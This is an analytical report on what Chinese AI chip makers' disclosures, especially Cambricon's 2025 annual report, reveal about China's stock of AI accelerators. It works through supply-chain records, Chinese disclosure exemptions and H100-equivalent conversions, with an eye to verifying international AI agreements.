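# What Chinese AI chip makers' disclosures reveal about China's stock of accelerators

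## What a sales record can say about a national chip stock

An AI accelerator is a data-centre chip, or a card carrying one, built to train or run AI models. It multiplies large grids of numbers far faster than the general-purpose processor in an ordinary server. Most comparisons use the H100, which the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022, as the baseline. Large AI models need thousands of accelerators working together, so the number in a country gives a rough idea of how much AI that country can train and run.

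That number is hard to find for China, but outsiders do have the annual reports, quarterly accounts and stock-market listing documents of the companies that make accelerators there. All of these state revenue, and some also state how many chips the company made and sold.

Huawei, best known for telecoms equipment, is the largest Chinese maker and sells the Ascend line of chips. Cambricon sells the Siyuan line, and Hygon sells an accelerator called the DCU. The internet companies Alibaba and Baidu have their own chip businesses, T-Head and Kunlunxin respectively. Smaller makers include Moore Threads, Enflame and Iluvatar CoreX. According to *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, at least nine Chinese firms had each shipped more than 10,000 chips by early 2026, and Huawei, Baidu and Alibaba had each shipped several hundred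 thousand. Ma also cites figures from the market research company IDC, which put shipments in China at over 1.9 million units in the first half of 2025. Nvidia still had about 62 percent of that market, and Chinese chips had about 35 percent.

### From wafer to data centre

Most of the Chinese makers are fabless, meaning they design chips and pay other companies to manufacture them. Manufacturing starts at a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The largest in China is SMIC. The foundry processes silicon discs called wafers, which are then cut into many pieces called dies. The share of dies that work, known as the yield, drops steeply as dies get larger. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world's computing power, thinks this is probably why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the Ascend 910C, its leading 2025 chip, to two of about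 400 in the Ascend 950 that followed.

Next, a packaging plant mounts the logic dies, which do the computing, on a silicon base beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply them with data. The packaged chip goes onto a card or module, a server builder puts several of these into a server, and a data centre operator installs the servers in racks, with a written record made at each hand-over.

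| Step | Who does it | Record | What the record counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing wafers | Foundry | Wafer shipments, invoices to the designer | Wafers, at best dies |
| Packaging with memory | Packaging plant | Delivery papers | Packaged chips |
| Selling the chip or card | Chip maker | Revenue; in some annual reports a table of units made, sold and left in stock | Chips or cards |
| Building servers | Server builder | Purchase and sales invoices | Servers |
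| Installing them | Data centre operator | Receiving reports, inventory logs | Chips on site |

Foundries and listed chip makers publish some of these figures, within the limits of Chinese disclosure rules. Other companies mostly keep their records private.

Chip counts tend to go wrong because people use the word "chip" for dies made, chips packaged, chips sold and chips installed, which are four different numbers. The Ascend 910C and 950 each hold two logic dies. *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on simulating atoms with Ascend 910 hardware, describes computing nodes with four such packages each, so one node can be counted as one server, four chips or eight dies. Anyone who estimates Huawei's dies from a foundry's output and reports them as chips doubles the production figure.

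A working die still needs memory to become a finished chip, and Epoch AI thinks the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's production in 2026. Dies can be stored until memory is available. Epoch AI says Huawei stockpiled logic wafers and HBM through 2024 and 2025, so a foundry may have made a die well before the year the finished chip was packaged. Counting HBM stacks instead could miss some chips, because one version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR, probably uses slower, easier-to-get memory rather than HBM.

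Chips are usually installed some time after the chip maker sells them, and they often go first to an intermediary, such as a server builder or a distributor with a warehouse. In its *AI Chip Sales* database, Epoch AI aims to count chips that are delivered and ready for use, but it warns that they can take additional time to come online. Counts of installed chips are rarer. In a September 2025 keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, the Huawei executive Eric Xu (2025) said that the company had deployed more than 300 of its Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs for over 20 customers. Each of these machines has up to 384 Ascend 910C chips, so 300 full machines would hold about 115,000 chips, or 230,000 dies. The true figure could be higher, because Huawei had deployed more than 300 machines, or lower, because some may have fewer than 384 chips.

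### What draft agreements ask of makers' records

Interest in such counts comes partly from proposals for international agreements to limit AI training, whose parties would need to know where the chips are. When they wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) knew of no central tracking of the millions of chips already in existence. They argued for tracking chips through the supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres, because a missing accelerator is hard to tell from any other computer at a distance. In their low-tech version, a state declares the accelerators it holds, and inspectors then visit the declared sites and check a random sample.

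Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals and found the same split useful, with declarations bringing most existing chips under control and detection looking for any that stayed hidden. They count sales records among the tools for detection. The Epoch AI data they cite show how much such records can identify today. The data match 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips worldwide to an owning company, and another 1.12 million are labelled only "China".

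*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt to the most ambitious AI development. Within 120 days, each party would submit a register of every chip cluster above a threshold of 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025), listing location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. Parties would update the register at least every 90 days, and inspectors would track newly made chips from fabrication onward.

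For chips that already exist, an appendix relies on sales records, which manufacturers and distributors would supply for the previous few years in enough detail to show who bought what. It lists Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Huawei as major makers, Cerebras and Groq as examples of startups, and Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo as server builders. Huawei is the only Chinese chip maker listed, though the words "and others" after the startups could include Cambricon and other Chinese makers.

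Domestic authorities would get the complete records, and foreign inspectors could spot-check samples. Scher and colleagues expect that even a classified state project will have bought its chips through a channel that left a trace. This is more plausible where the chip maker is independent of the state. The draft's ratings also seem reversed if foreign inspectors see only samples. It rates supply chain tracking as very useful for foreign inspectors at every cluster size down to the 16-chip threshold, but as "somewhat useful" for domestic authorities at 100 chips and below.

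This approach is modelled on nuclear arms control. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how states declare their nuclear material and inspectors check the accounts on site. These checks test whether a declaration is correct. It is harder to test whether it is complete, and the older nuclear inspection system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. For chips, Baker lists under-reported production as one route to a hidden stock, and suggests instruments on the chip-making machines, checks on what a factory buys and monitoring of what it ships. These measures cannot cover production from before they began. Published accounts can, and they also have the advantage that firms wrote them for investors, before any treaty gave them a reason to distort the numbers.

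Private paperwork would add detail because it follows individual chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes that a verifier check the locations and owners of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how to do this with paperwork for American exports. An auditor picks chips at random and follows each one through the invoice, the bill of lading, the transport log and the receiving facility's intake record. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low because people forge documents, companies obscure their ownership, and the trail gets hard to follow once small resellers have the goods. They think the method would work on its own against actors of low to moderate sophistication, but a government is more sophisticated than that.

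### Stock and flow

A sales record counts a flow, the chips that changed hands in some period. A declaration concerns a stock, all the accelerators that exist in a country on one date. An identity connects them:

*stock today = earlier stock + domestic sales + imports − exports − retirements*

Domestic sales here means all the chips Chinese makers have sold since the earlier date. Imports include smuggled chips, and exports include any chip that left the country, new or used. A Chinese maker's filing is evidence only about the domestic sales term.

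A sales record omits chips that a maker has produced but not sold, although a complete declaration of the country's stock would list them. If a firm has made 100,000 accelerators and sold 80,000, the other 20,000 are in the country but not in any sales figure. A listed company's annual report can fill this gap, because it includes a table of production, sales and inventory. Chips that Huawei, Alibaba or Baidu install in their own data centres are harder to account for, because they are in use but were never sold to an outside customer.

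Imports are the biggest gap. By IDC's market shares, Chinese makers accounted for only about a third of the market in the first half of 2025, so even perfect filings from all of them would have missed most of the inflow. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the US rule of 13 January 2026 that permits sales of advanced AI chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, a close relative of the H100. As of July 2026 the US government had not ruled out authorising more, according to FDD (2026), another think tank. For legal imports, the US government can get quantities and end users from licence applications and export filings, but, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, these records add up past shipments and do not show what is on site now.

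Chinese chip makers' sales records don't cover smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China. The gap between those figures is about as large as Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total 2026 output, measured in H100 equivalents. Physical inspections can also miss smuggled chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that three men with ties to the server builder Super Micro showed inspectors dummy servers with serial-number stickers in place of machines that had already gone to China.

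Retirements look minor by comparison. Epoch AI leaves them out of its sales database because accelerators last for several years and sales have grown so fast that recent chips dominate the total. The same growth keeps the "earlier stock" term small, so a count that starts only a few years back misses little. Retirements could become more contentious under a treaty. The draft counts a broken or surplus chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction. Cards that an operator scrapped before the agreement have no certificate, so an inspector who adds up old sales will find more chips than the declaration lists, even if nobody is at fault.

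### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

A simple count of chips means little because it weights weak and strong chips equally, so analysts convert counts into H100-equivalents. A chip's H100-equivalent is its rated 8-bit computing speed divided by that of the H100. "8-bit" refers to the length of the numbers used in the calculation. Chips process shorter numbers faster but less precisely. Speed is usually given in TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) or PFLOPS (thousands of TFLOPS).

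Take the Ascend 950. Xu gave its 8-bit speed as 1 PFLOPS, or 1,000 TFLOPS. The H100 datasheet from Nvidia lists 3,958 TFLOPS for the main version of the chip, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique that exploits a regular pattern of zeros in the data and, Nvidia says, doubles the standard speed. The comparable figure is half, 1,979. So:

*1,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.505*

A shipment of 100,000 Ascend 950s therefore counts as about 50,500 H100-equivalents. An analyst who forgets to halve the datasheet figure gets 0.25 H100-equivalents per chip and undercounts the shipment by about half.

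The draft treaty defines the unit as 989 TFLOPS at 16 bits, or alternatively as speed multiplied by bit length. The two definitions give nearly the same result for the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI finds that the choice between them seldom matters. The number format behind a maker's quoted speed does matter. Xu said the 384-chip SuperPoD delivers 300 PFLOPS, or about 780 TFLOPS per Ascend 910C, but gave no format. Each chip is worth 0.79 of an H100 if that figure is for 16 bits, but only 0.39 if it is for 8 bits.

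Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production points to the higher value. The estimate is 1.07 million Ascend 950s and 430,000 910Cs, together equivalent to 880,000 H100s. The 950s account for about 540,000 of these, which leaves 340,000 for the 910Cs, or 0.79 each. Oddly, this rates the older chip above the Ascend 950, which Epoch AI calls Huawei's most powerful. H100-equivalents count only rated arithmetic speed. Memory, networking and software also affect a chip's performance in use, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips probably perform below their rating because the company's software is less mature.

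The draft treaty uses memory in one place, its test for which clusters belong in the register. A cluster belongs there if it exceeds 16 H100s in computing speed or in memory, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total. It takes 32 Ascend 950s to pass the speed threshold, but nine of the 950DT version, at 144 gigabytes each, or eleven of the 950PR, at 128 gigabytes each, are enough to pass the memory threshold. An inspector whose sales record gives the number of chips but not the model could not tell whether a buyer of ten had to declare them.

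## What Chinese rules make chip firms disclose and let them withhold

How much a Chinese chip maker has to publish depends mainly on whether and where it has sold shares or bonds to the public. Only companies listed on the mainland regularly publish how many chips they make and sell.

| Type of firm | What it publishes | How often | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed in Shanghai | Accounts, unit table, revenue by product and region, customer and supplier totals | Once a year | Accounts audited |
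| | Shorter reports, mostly in money terms | Half-year, first and third quarters | Usually none |
| Listed in Hong Kong | Accounts, share of sales to the largest customers | Annual and half-year | Annual accounts only |
| Applying to list | Prospectus covering about three years, answers to the exchange's questions | Once, with updates | Annual accounts |
| Unlisted, with public bonds | Accounts | Annual and half-year | Annual accounts only |
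| Unlisted, no public bonds | Whatever it chooses | Whenever it chooses | Optional |

China's Securities Law requires listed companies to publish an annual report within four months of the end of the year and a half-year report within two months of the end of June. The exchanges also require short reports for the first and third quarters. Only the annual report includes the unit table, so a chip sold in January may not appear in a published count until April of the following year. That is much slower than the 90-day updates in the draft treaty. Between annual reports, outsiders can see only revenue. Cambricon's quarterly revenue in 2025 was 1.11, 1.77, 1.73 and 1.89 billion yuan, or 6.5 billion yuan (about $900 million) for the year.

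Hong Kong's rules require less detail about products. HKEX's *Guide on Preparation of Annual Report* (2024) explains that the exchange's listing rules set the minimum contents of annual reports, and that its staff review the reports and publish their findings each year. A company must give the percentage of sales that went to its largest customer and to its five largest combined, but not customer names or a table of units. A company listed in both places, such as the foundry SMIC, must satisfy both sets of rules.

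Companies applying to list have to explain more than listed companies do. The Shanghai exchange sends an applicant written questions about its prospectus, and the applicant publishes its answers. An examiner who doubts a sudden rise in revenue can ask about the orders behind it, so the answers can contain details that never appear in an annual report. The exchange can also question a listed company about its later reports, but it does so selectively.

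Listed companies write a new prospectus when they want to raise more money. Cambricon sought up to 4.98 billion yuan from at most 35 investors in its *Prospectus for the 2025 Issue of A Shares to Specific Investors* (2025). The document covers 2022 to the first quarter of 2025, so it updated some figures well before the next annual report. It lists as a risk that Cambricon's five largest customers had provided over 80 percent of revenue in every period.

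Unlisted firms do not have to disclose anything to the public unless they have issued public bonds. Huawei, which is unlisted, publishes an annual report voluntarily. Firms with public bonds must publish accounts, but bondholders mostly want to know whether the firm can repay them, and the accounts do not have to show how many chips it made or sold.

### The tables that matter for a count

The most direct evidence is the production, sales and inventory table. It has a row for each main product, with the number of units made, sold and left in stock, and the percentage change in each from the year before. A reader can use the last of these to work out the opening stock, and then check the row:

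*opening stock + units made − units sold = closing stock*

If the two sides differ, some units probably left the warehouse without a sale, for instance as samples, scrap or equipment for the company's own use.

The table's weakness is that the company chooses the rows. Cambricon's *2025 Annual Report*, for example, combines data-centre accelerators and edge chips, the small, cheap AI chips used in cameras and other devices, in a single row for "chips and cards", with 117,436 units sold. The company does separate the two in its revenue table, where the cloud line brought in 6,477 million yuan and the edge line 3.4 million.

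The revenue table also splits sales by region. Cambricon's sales outside mainland China came to only 67,082 yuan in 2025, so nearly everything it sold that year counts as domestic sales in a calculation of China's stock. It also reports that 99 percent of revenue came from direct sales rather than distributors. Direct sales include those to server makers, which are among Cambricon's customers, so the share that went to companies that use the chips may be lower than 99 percent.

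Cambricon states that its five largest customers bought 5,760 million yuan of goods, 88.66 percent of the year's sales, but it ticks "not applicable" under the heading for a list of these customers. Since the company reports sales to them, the tick can only mean that it is not listing them.

The next item on the form asks whether any one customer took more than half of sales, whether any of the top five are new, or whether the company depends heavily on a few buyers. Here Cambricon ticks "applicable" and explains that its third-largest customer is a long-standing partner and the other four are new. It gives the amounts for the four new ones. It gives none for the third, but anyone can get that by subtracting the other four from the total:

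| Customer | Status in 2025 | Sales, million yuan | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | New | 1,703 | 26.2% |
| Second | New | 1,401 | 21.6% |
| Third | Long-standing | 1,238 (by subtraction) | 19.1% |
| Fourth | New | 764 | 11.8% |
| Fifth | New | 655 | 10.1% |

So a reader learns how much each large buyer spent, and that most of the 2025 revenue came from customers who were new that year, but not who they are. The amounts could still help identify the buyers. If investigators later found a purchase of about 1.4 billion yuan in a company's accounts, they could try to match it to the second row.

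Matching is harder with state buyers. The form requires companies to count customers under common control as one, except those under the same state asset-management body. Two state-owned companies with the same ultimate owner can therefore take up two places in the top five, so the five buyers listed may not all be independent of each other.

Cambricon doesn't name its suppliers either, but it reports that the largest provided 4,198 million yuan of goods, or 55.34 percent of its purchases. That implies total purchases of about 7.6 billion yuan, while the goods it sold that year had cost it 2.9 billion. Part of the difference went into inventory, which grew by about 3.2 billion yuan, mainly because Cambricon held more raw materials. A supplier table can therefore be an early sign of chips that the company has yet to finish or sell. The inventory column in the unit table leaves out unfinished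 chips because it counts finished products.

Companies also report sales to related parties, such as firms with the same owner. Cambricon reports no such sales to its top five customers, which together account for nearly 90% of its revenue. Related-party sales could make up most of the revenue of a chip unit inside a large internet company, such as Alibaba's T-Head. A parent company's group revenue excludes sales between its own subsidiaries, so outsiders would need the chip unit's own accounts to see them.

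### Who vouches for the numbers

The accounting firm Pan-China gave a clean opinion on Cambricon's 2025 financial statements, which include revenue, the cost of goods sold and the value of inventory. The unit table is in management's discussion of the business. Auditors read that chapter for conflicts with the accounts, but their opinion does not cover it, so the unit figures are unaudited.

On the second page of the annual report, the directors guarantee that the whole document, including the unit table, is true, accurate and complete, and they accept individual and joint liability for it. They made a similar commitment in the 2025 prospectus, which also warns that approval by the securities regulator or the exchange does not guarantee that the contents are accurate.

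Of the 5,517 listed companies that had published 2025 accounts by 30 April 2026, 5,303, or about 96 percent, had clean audit opinions, according to the *Accounting Supervision Report on Listed Companies' 2025 Annual Financial Statements* (2026) from the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC). A clean opinion is therefore little evidence about any one company's accounts. CSRC staff reviewed a sample of the accounts and still found mistakes, including in how companies recorded revenue.

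One of these mistakes could distort a chip count. A trading company had handled exports for suppliers who had already found their own buyers. It bore very little risk on the goods but recorded their full value as revenue, which raised the question of whether it should have recorded only its own cut. A chip maker that recorded sales of another firm's servers in the same way would appear to have sold far more chips than it had. Revenue can also overstate chip sales when the accounts are correct. Cambricon sells some complete clusters, which combine its own cards with partners' servers, storage and network equipment, so revenue from such a sale can include a lot of hardware that Cambricon did not make.

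### What a company may leave out

The CSRC has moved from requiring advance approval for omissions to letting companies decide and checking afterwards. Under its 2007 *Standard No. 2* on annual reports, a company needed the exchange's permission to withhold a commercial secret. The 2017 version let companies decide for themselves, provided they explained the omission in detail in the relevant chapter, but the CSRC kept the power to order disclosure.

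The current rules are the CSRC's *Provisions on the Deferral and Exemption of Information Disclosure by Listed Companies* (2025), which took effect on 1 July 2025. The Shanghai Stock Exchange (2025) put the matching clauses of its main-board listing rules into effect the same day. Cambricon trades on the exchange's STAR Market for technology companies, which has its own listing rules.

The provisions create two grounds for a disclosure exemption. The first is state secrets, which the CSRC defines broadly to include anything whose publication might breach the state's secrecy rules or "management requirements", a phrase the provisions do not define. The company needs solid evidence that the information qualifies. If it does, the company must keep it out of its reports, press releases, interviews and answers to investors.

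The second ground is commercial secrets. A company can withhold core technology if publication could lead to unfair competition. It can also withhold its own business information, or a customer's or supplier's, if publication could breach someone's trade secrets or seriously harm their interests. A catch-all covers any other serious harm. The CSRC's *Explanatory Note* to the provisions (2025) says the protection for a company's own business information was added as a result of a public consultation, which drew 24 comments.

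A company that withholds information as a commercial secret must publish it promptly if the reason for secrecy goes away, if the information becomes hard to keep secret, or if it leaks or rumours about it reach the market. Read literally, this clause could end a chip maker's right to withhold a customer's name once newspapers have reported it. The clause applies only to commercial secrets, so a rumour about a classified buyer would not trigger it.

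A company must publish its annual report, but to protect a secret it can replace a name with a code, merge several figures into a total, or remove the key details. Between regular reports, it can withhold an announcement entirely, such as one about a large contract, if even an edited version might reveal the secret. A big order for accelerators could therefore go unannounced, although the revenue would still enter the accounts later.

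The company first decides what to omit, under a procedure its board has approved. The board secretary records each omission, the chairman signs the record, and the company keeps it for at least ten years. Within ten days of publishing an annual, half-year or quarterly report, the company sends the records for that period to the local CSRC office and the exchange. The CSRC says that the range of omissions should in principle stay as it was when the company first listed, and that a company needs solid evidence to widen it. Outsiders can roughly check for this by comparing a new report with the original prospectus to see which details have disappeared.

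The log must state which document the company edited, how it edited it and what type of information it removed. The CSRC gives customer and supplier names as an example of a type. For commercial secrets, the company must also record its reasons, the likely effects of disclosure and a list of the people who know the information. A foreign inspector with access to the log would learn that a company had withheld its customers' names, but the log need not include the names.

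Ordinary readers get much less. The provisions require a company that delayed an announcement to explain the delay when it publishes. They don't require a company to explain why it removed details from an annual report, though the annual report form has a heading where companies state whether they have withheld anything.

Cambricon used the exemption in its 2025 report. It marked the exemption "applicable" and said that it had withheld information that could hurt its operations and damage its interests or those of related parties, and that it had followed its internal procedure for recording and approving this. It did not say what the information was or which chapter it came from. The customer and supplier names are the obvious guess, but Cambricon does not connect them to the exemption, which could also cover other details.

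Cambricon's readers know only that something is missing, but a company can say what it has left out. Shangyang, a small technology company whose shares trade over the counter, stated near the front of its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) that it had omitted the names of its main customers and suppliers because of confidentiality clauses in its contracts and growing competition.

China's securities regulator, the CSRC, writes in its explanatory note that it suspected a few companies of abusing exemptions to avoid disclosure. Others had used their secret work as advertising, which risked giving the secrets away. The 2025 provisions ban both practices.

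### Which way the incentives bias a count

Chip makers that want to impress investors have an incentive to report higher revenue. In October 2025 Cambricon raised 3.985 billion yuan by selling 3.33 million new shares at 1,195.02 yuan each, and its employees also receive shares under an incentive plan. A company selling shares and employees receiving them gain if sales look high, or if a sale is recorded in this year's accounts rather than next year's.

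Analysts often estimate the number of chips sold by dividing revenue by a price, so invented sales would make their count too high. Someone who compared that count with an honest national declaration would think chips were missing and might accuse the government of hiding them. Booking sales early does less damage because it moves chips from one year to another, which distorts yearly figures but hardly changes a total over several years.

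Under the 2019 version of the Securities Law, a company that publishes false or seriously incomplete information faces a fine of 1 to 10 million yuan, and the managers responsible face separate fines. The maximum company fine is about 0.15 percent of Cambricon's 2025 revenue, so it would not deter a firm of that size by itself. Criminal cases and investors' lawsuits are probably the stronger deterrent. The Shenzhen Stock Exchange (2026) reports that the CSRC had pursued 159 cases of financial fraud since 2024 and had passed 112 leads on suspected crimes to the police. Given that there are more than 5,500 listed companies, these figures suggest that fraud is uncommon but does occur, though they exclude undetected fraud.

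US sanctions give Chinese chip makers a reason to disclose less. Cambricon and some of its subsidiaries are on the Entity List, the US government's register of foreign organisations that American suppliers need a licence to sell to. Cambricon tells investors that this puts its supply chain at risk. This gives it a good reason not to name the supplier behind 55 percent of its purchases, since the name would show US officials which company to pressure. The same worry may explain why it publishes so little about its chips. The newest chip named in its annual report's list of data-centre products is the Siyuan 370, launched in 2021. Analysts need to know the model to calculate H100-equivalents, and the report does not identify the chips behind the 2025 boom.

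The clearest evidence of official pressure for discretion concerns classified work, which the 2025 provisions forbid companies to reveal or boast about. The evidence is weaker for ordinary commercial sales. The provisions do not instruct companies to understate their revenue, and doing so would still be a false statement.

Withholding information affects a chip count differently from falsifying it. If Cambricon hides a customer's name, its total revenue and any estimate of its total sales stay the same, but the estimate of who owns the chips gets worse. If a company removed its unit table, analysts would have to estimate units from revenue and a guessed price, which would make the count less certain without biasing it up or down. The count becomes too low when analysts treat a missing figure as zero, or when a maker avoids the disclosure rules by staying private.

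For someone checking a declaration, a count that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because undeclared chips can go unnoticed. If the count is too high, the government can answer the awkward questions that follow by showing where the chips went or that a company had faked its sales.

The penalties also offer less protection against this second error. They deter a company from deceiving investors on its own initiative, but the CSRC is part of the government that would write the declaration. If that government wanted a company to keep a large sale secret, the company would have little to fear from the CSRC.

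## Cambricon, from annual report to chip count

Most Chinese chip makers publish revenue but not unit numbers, so analysts usually estimate the units with a division:

*units sold = accelerator revenue ÷ average selling price*

The average selling price is the revenue from a product divided by the units sold, so dividing revenue by the true average price gives the exact number of units. Usually an analyst has only the revenue and takes the price from press reports, brokers' notes or resellers' quotes. Any error in the price carries over to the count, so an assumed price that is 10 percent too low makes the count 11 percent too high.

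Quoted prices often differ from what customers pay. Large buyers get discounts, and Chinese quotes may include 13 percent value-added tax, which revenue excludes. A maker may also sell two models at different prices, or raise its price halfway through the year.

Revenue is another source of error, because it can include more than chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a server with eight H100s sells for about 38 percent more than the eight chips alone. If a maker sold a quarter of its chips inside servers at that premium, dividing its total revenue by the price of a bare chip would overstate the number of chips by 9.5 percent.

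Nvidia's disclosures give some idea of how large these errors are. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's revenue model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is about 8 percent too high for Hopper and 15 percent too low for Blackwell, although the total is only 2 percent off. The errors are probably larger for a Chinese maker that publishes only revenue, because Epoch AI's model for Nvidia also benefits from the company's quarterly comments on its product mix.

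Cambricon publishes both revenue and a unit table, so an analyst can work out its price instead of guessing it.

### From the unit table to 110,000 chips

Working backwards from Cambricon's percentage changes gives the 2024 figures:

| | 2025 | Change | 2024 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units made | 127,673 | +409.84% | 25,042 |
| Units sold | 117,436 | +201.57% | about 38,940 |
| Units in stock at year end | 857,057 | +0.63% | about 851,690 |
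| Cloud revenue, million yuan | 6,477 | +455.34% | 1,166 |
| Edge revenue, million yuan | 3.39 | −48.12% | 6.54 |

Cambricon's unit figures combine data-centre and edge chips. To separate them, Epoch AI starts from the fact that Cambricon sold about 13,900 more units than it made in 2024. It assumes that all 25,042 units made that year were Siyuan 590s, the data-centre chip Cambricon launched in 2023, and that Cambricon sold them all within the year. On those assumptions, the other 13,900 or so units sold were edge chips from older stock.

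Cambricon earned 6.54 million yuan from edge chips in 2024, or about 471 yuan (roughly $65) each. If the price was the same in 2025, that year's edge revenue of 3.39 million yuan came from about 7,200 chips. Subtracting these from the 117,436 units sold leaves 110,232 Siyuan 590s.

Dividing cloud revenue by these counts gives an average price of about 46,600 yuan per chip in 2024 and 58,800 yuan in 2025. Because these prices are calculated from Cambricon's revenue, multiplying them by the counts will always return that revenue and can't verify either the prices or the counts.

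Epoch AI has some outside evidence. Other analysts put 2024 shipments of the 590 at 25,000 to 26,000, though they don't publish their models and may have used some of the same sources. Press reports from September 2025 gave a market price of 60,000 to 80,000 yuan. The implied 2025 price is just below that range, but adding value-added tax, which the quotes may have included, raises it to about 66,400 yuan, within the range.

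### What the 857,000 stored units are

The closing stock is more than seven times the number of units Cambricon sold in 2025. If the units in stock were all 590s, a count based on sales would miss most of the accelerators Cambricon had made.

The accounts rule this out. At the start of 2025, Cambricon's finished goods had cost it 255 million yuan in total, or about 300 yuan per stored unit. A 590 cost about 26,300 yuan to make in 2025, based on the cloud line's cost of sales and Epoch AI's count. At that cost, 255 million yuan would pay for only 9,700 chips, leaving nothing for the other 842,000 units.

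Most of the stored units are therefore probably old edge chips. Cambricon says it has sold more than a million of its Siyuan 220 edge chips, so a leftover batch of several hundred thousand is plausible. At the 2025 rate of about 7,200 edge chips a year, selling the stored units would take over a century. Cambricon had also written off 86 percent of the cost of its finished goods by the start of 2025, which suggests it did not expect to sell many of them at a good price.

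Cambricon does not say which products are in its stock. A few thousand older data-centre cards could be among them, but the stock's total cost is too low for there to be many more. Counting all 857,057 units as 590s would wrongly add the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s to China's stock of accelerators, nearly eight times the computing power of the 590s Cambricon sold in 2025.

### Testing the assumptions

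Cambricon had little reason to make more edge chips when it had 850,000 old ones unsold, which supports the idea that its 2024 production consisted of data-centre chips. Some of these could still have been older models, such as the Siyuan 370, although the research firm SemiAnalysis attributes all of Cambricon's 2024 revenue to the 590.

The accounts also support the assumption that Cambricon sold nearly everything it made in 2024. Its finished goods at the end of that year were worth only 36 million yuan after write-downs. Even if they were all 590s, that is about 1,800 chips at the 2024 cost, or 7 percent of the year's production. It is harder to rule out that Epoch AI's 2024 count is too low, because some of the 13,900 units that came out of older stock that year could have been 590s made in 2023.

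The price of edge chips has only a modest effect on the estimate of data-centre chips sold. If edge chips sold for half of 471 yuan in 2025, Cambricon sold about 14,400 of them and 103,000 data-centre chips. If they sold for twice 471 yuan, the figures are 3,600 and 113,800. A note on inventory provides another check on edge sales. Cambricon released 2.5 million yuan of earlier write-downs on finished goods in 2025 because it had sold or used the goods. At about 257 yuan per old unit, that is 9,700 units, somewhat above the estimate of 7,200 edge sales.

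The rise in the 590's price is harder to explain. Epoch AI suggests that ByteDance, which many observers believe was Cambricon's main customer in 2024, had negotiated a steep discount, and that new buyers in 2025 paid closer to the market rate. But Cambricon's gross margin on cloud products (the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods) fell from 57 to 55 percent, whereas the end of a discount alone would have raised it to about 66 percent.

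Epoch AI's own cross-check is also evidence against a special discount for ByteDance. Epoch AI cites reports that ByteDance bought about 20,000 chips, or 80 percent of the 2024 total, while the largest customer provided 79 percent of revenue. If that customer was ByteDance, it paid only about 5 percent less per chip than other customers.

Dividing Cambricon's cloud costs by Epoch AI's chip counts shows where the margin went:

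| Yuan per Siyuan 590 | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct materials | 10,400 | 13,300 | +27% |
| Packaging and testing | 2,500 | 3,100 | +22% |
| Manufacturing costs | 800 | 1,000 | +28% |
| Other materials | 6,400 | 8,900 | +39% |
| Total cost | 20,200 | 26,300 | +30% |
| Revenue | 46,600 | 58,800 | +26% |

Every kind of cost per chip rose by more than a fifth. Suppliers may have charged more, since Cambricon lists rising material prices as a risk. Or Epoch AI's count for 2024 may be too high, which would make both the price and the cost per chip look too low that year. At the 2025 price per chip, the 2024 cloud revenue would correspond to about 19,800 chips instead of 25,000. The outside estimates support 25,000, but the accounts are consistent with either figure.

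The 2025 count hardly depends on how many data-centre chips Cambricon sold in 2024. If it sold only 20,000 and all the other units were edge chips, the price per edge chip falls to about 345 yuan and the 2025 count drops from 110,200 to 107,600.

Cambricon's cloud line includes servers built around its own cards, so selling more chips in servers could have raised the average price. If servers carry a 38 percent premium, as in the H100 example, they could explain the whole rise only if Cambricon sold none of its chips in servers in 2024 and more than two thirds of them in servers in 2025. A shift to servers also wouldn't explain why packaging and testing cost 22 percent more per chip. The larger rise in "other materials" may reflect some shift to servers, but Cambricon does not define the category.

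Epoch AI took the 2025 count from Cambricon's unit table, so servers do not distort it as they would a count based on revenue. But Cambricon doesn't explain how the table treats cards sold inside its own servers. If the table leaves them out, the true number is higher than 110,000.

It is also unclear what counts as one unit. Cambricon's glossary includes base boards in its definition of a card. These are large circuit boards that hold several accelerator modules, often eight. If Cambricon counted eight modules and their board as nine units, the table would overstate the number of accelerators by 12.5 percent. If it counted a full board as one unit, the table would understate the number, but the average revenue per unit would then be several times the market price of a card. The actual average is close to that price, so Cambricon probably sells few base boards or counts their modules separately.

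With these caveats, 100,000 to 115,000 is a reasonable range for Cambricon's 2025 sales of accelerators. The conversion into H100-equivalents adds more uncertainty than the count does, because public figures for the 590's speed disagree:

| Basis | Siyuan 590 | H100-equivalents per chip | 110,232 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed, used by Epoch AI | 512 trillion operations per second | 0.26 | 28,500 |
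| Speed times bit length, from the broker Bernstein | 4,493 | 0.28 | 31,300 |
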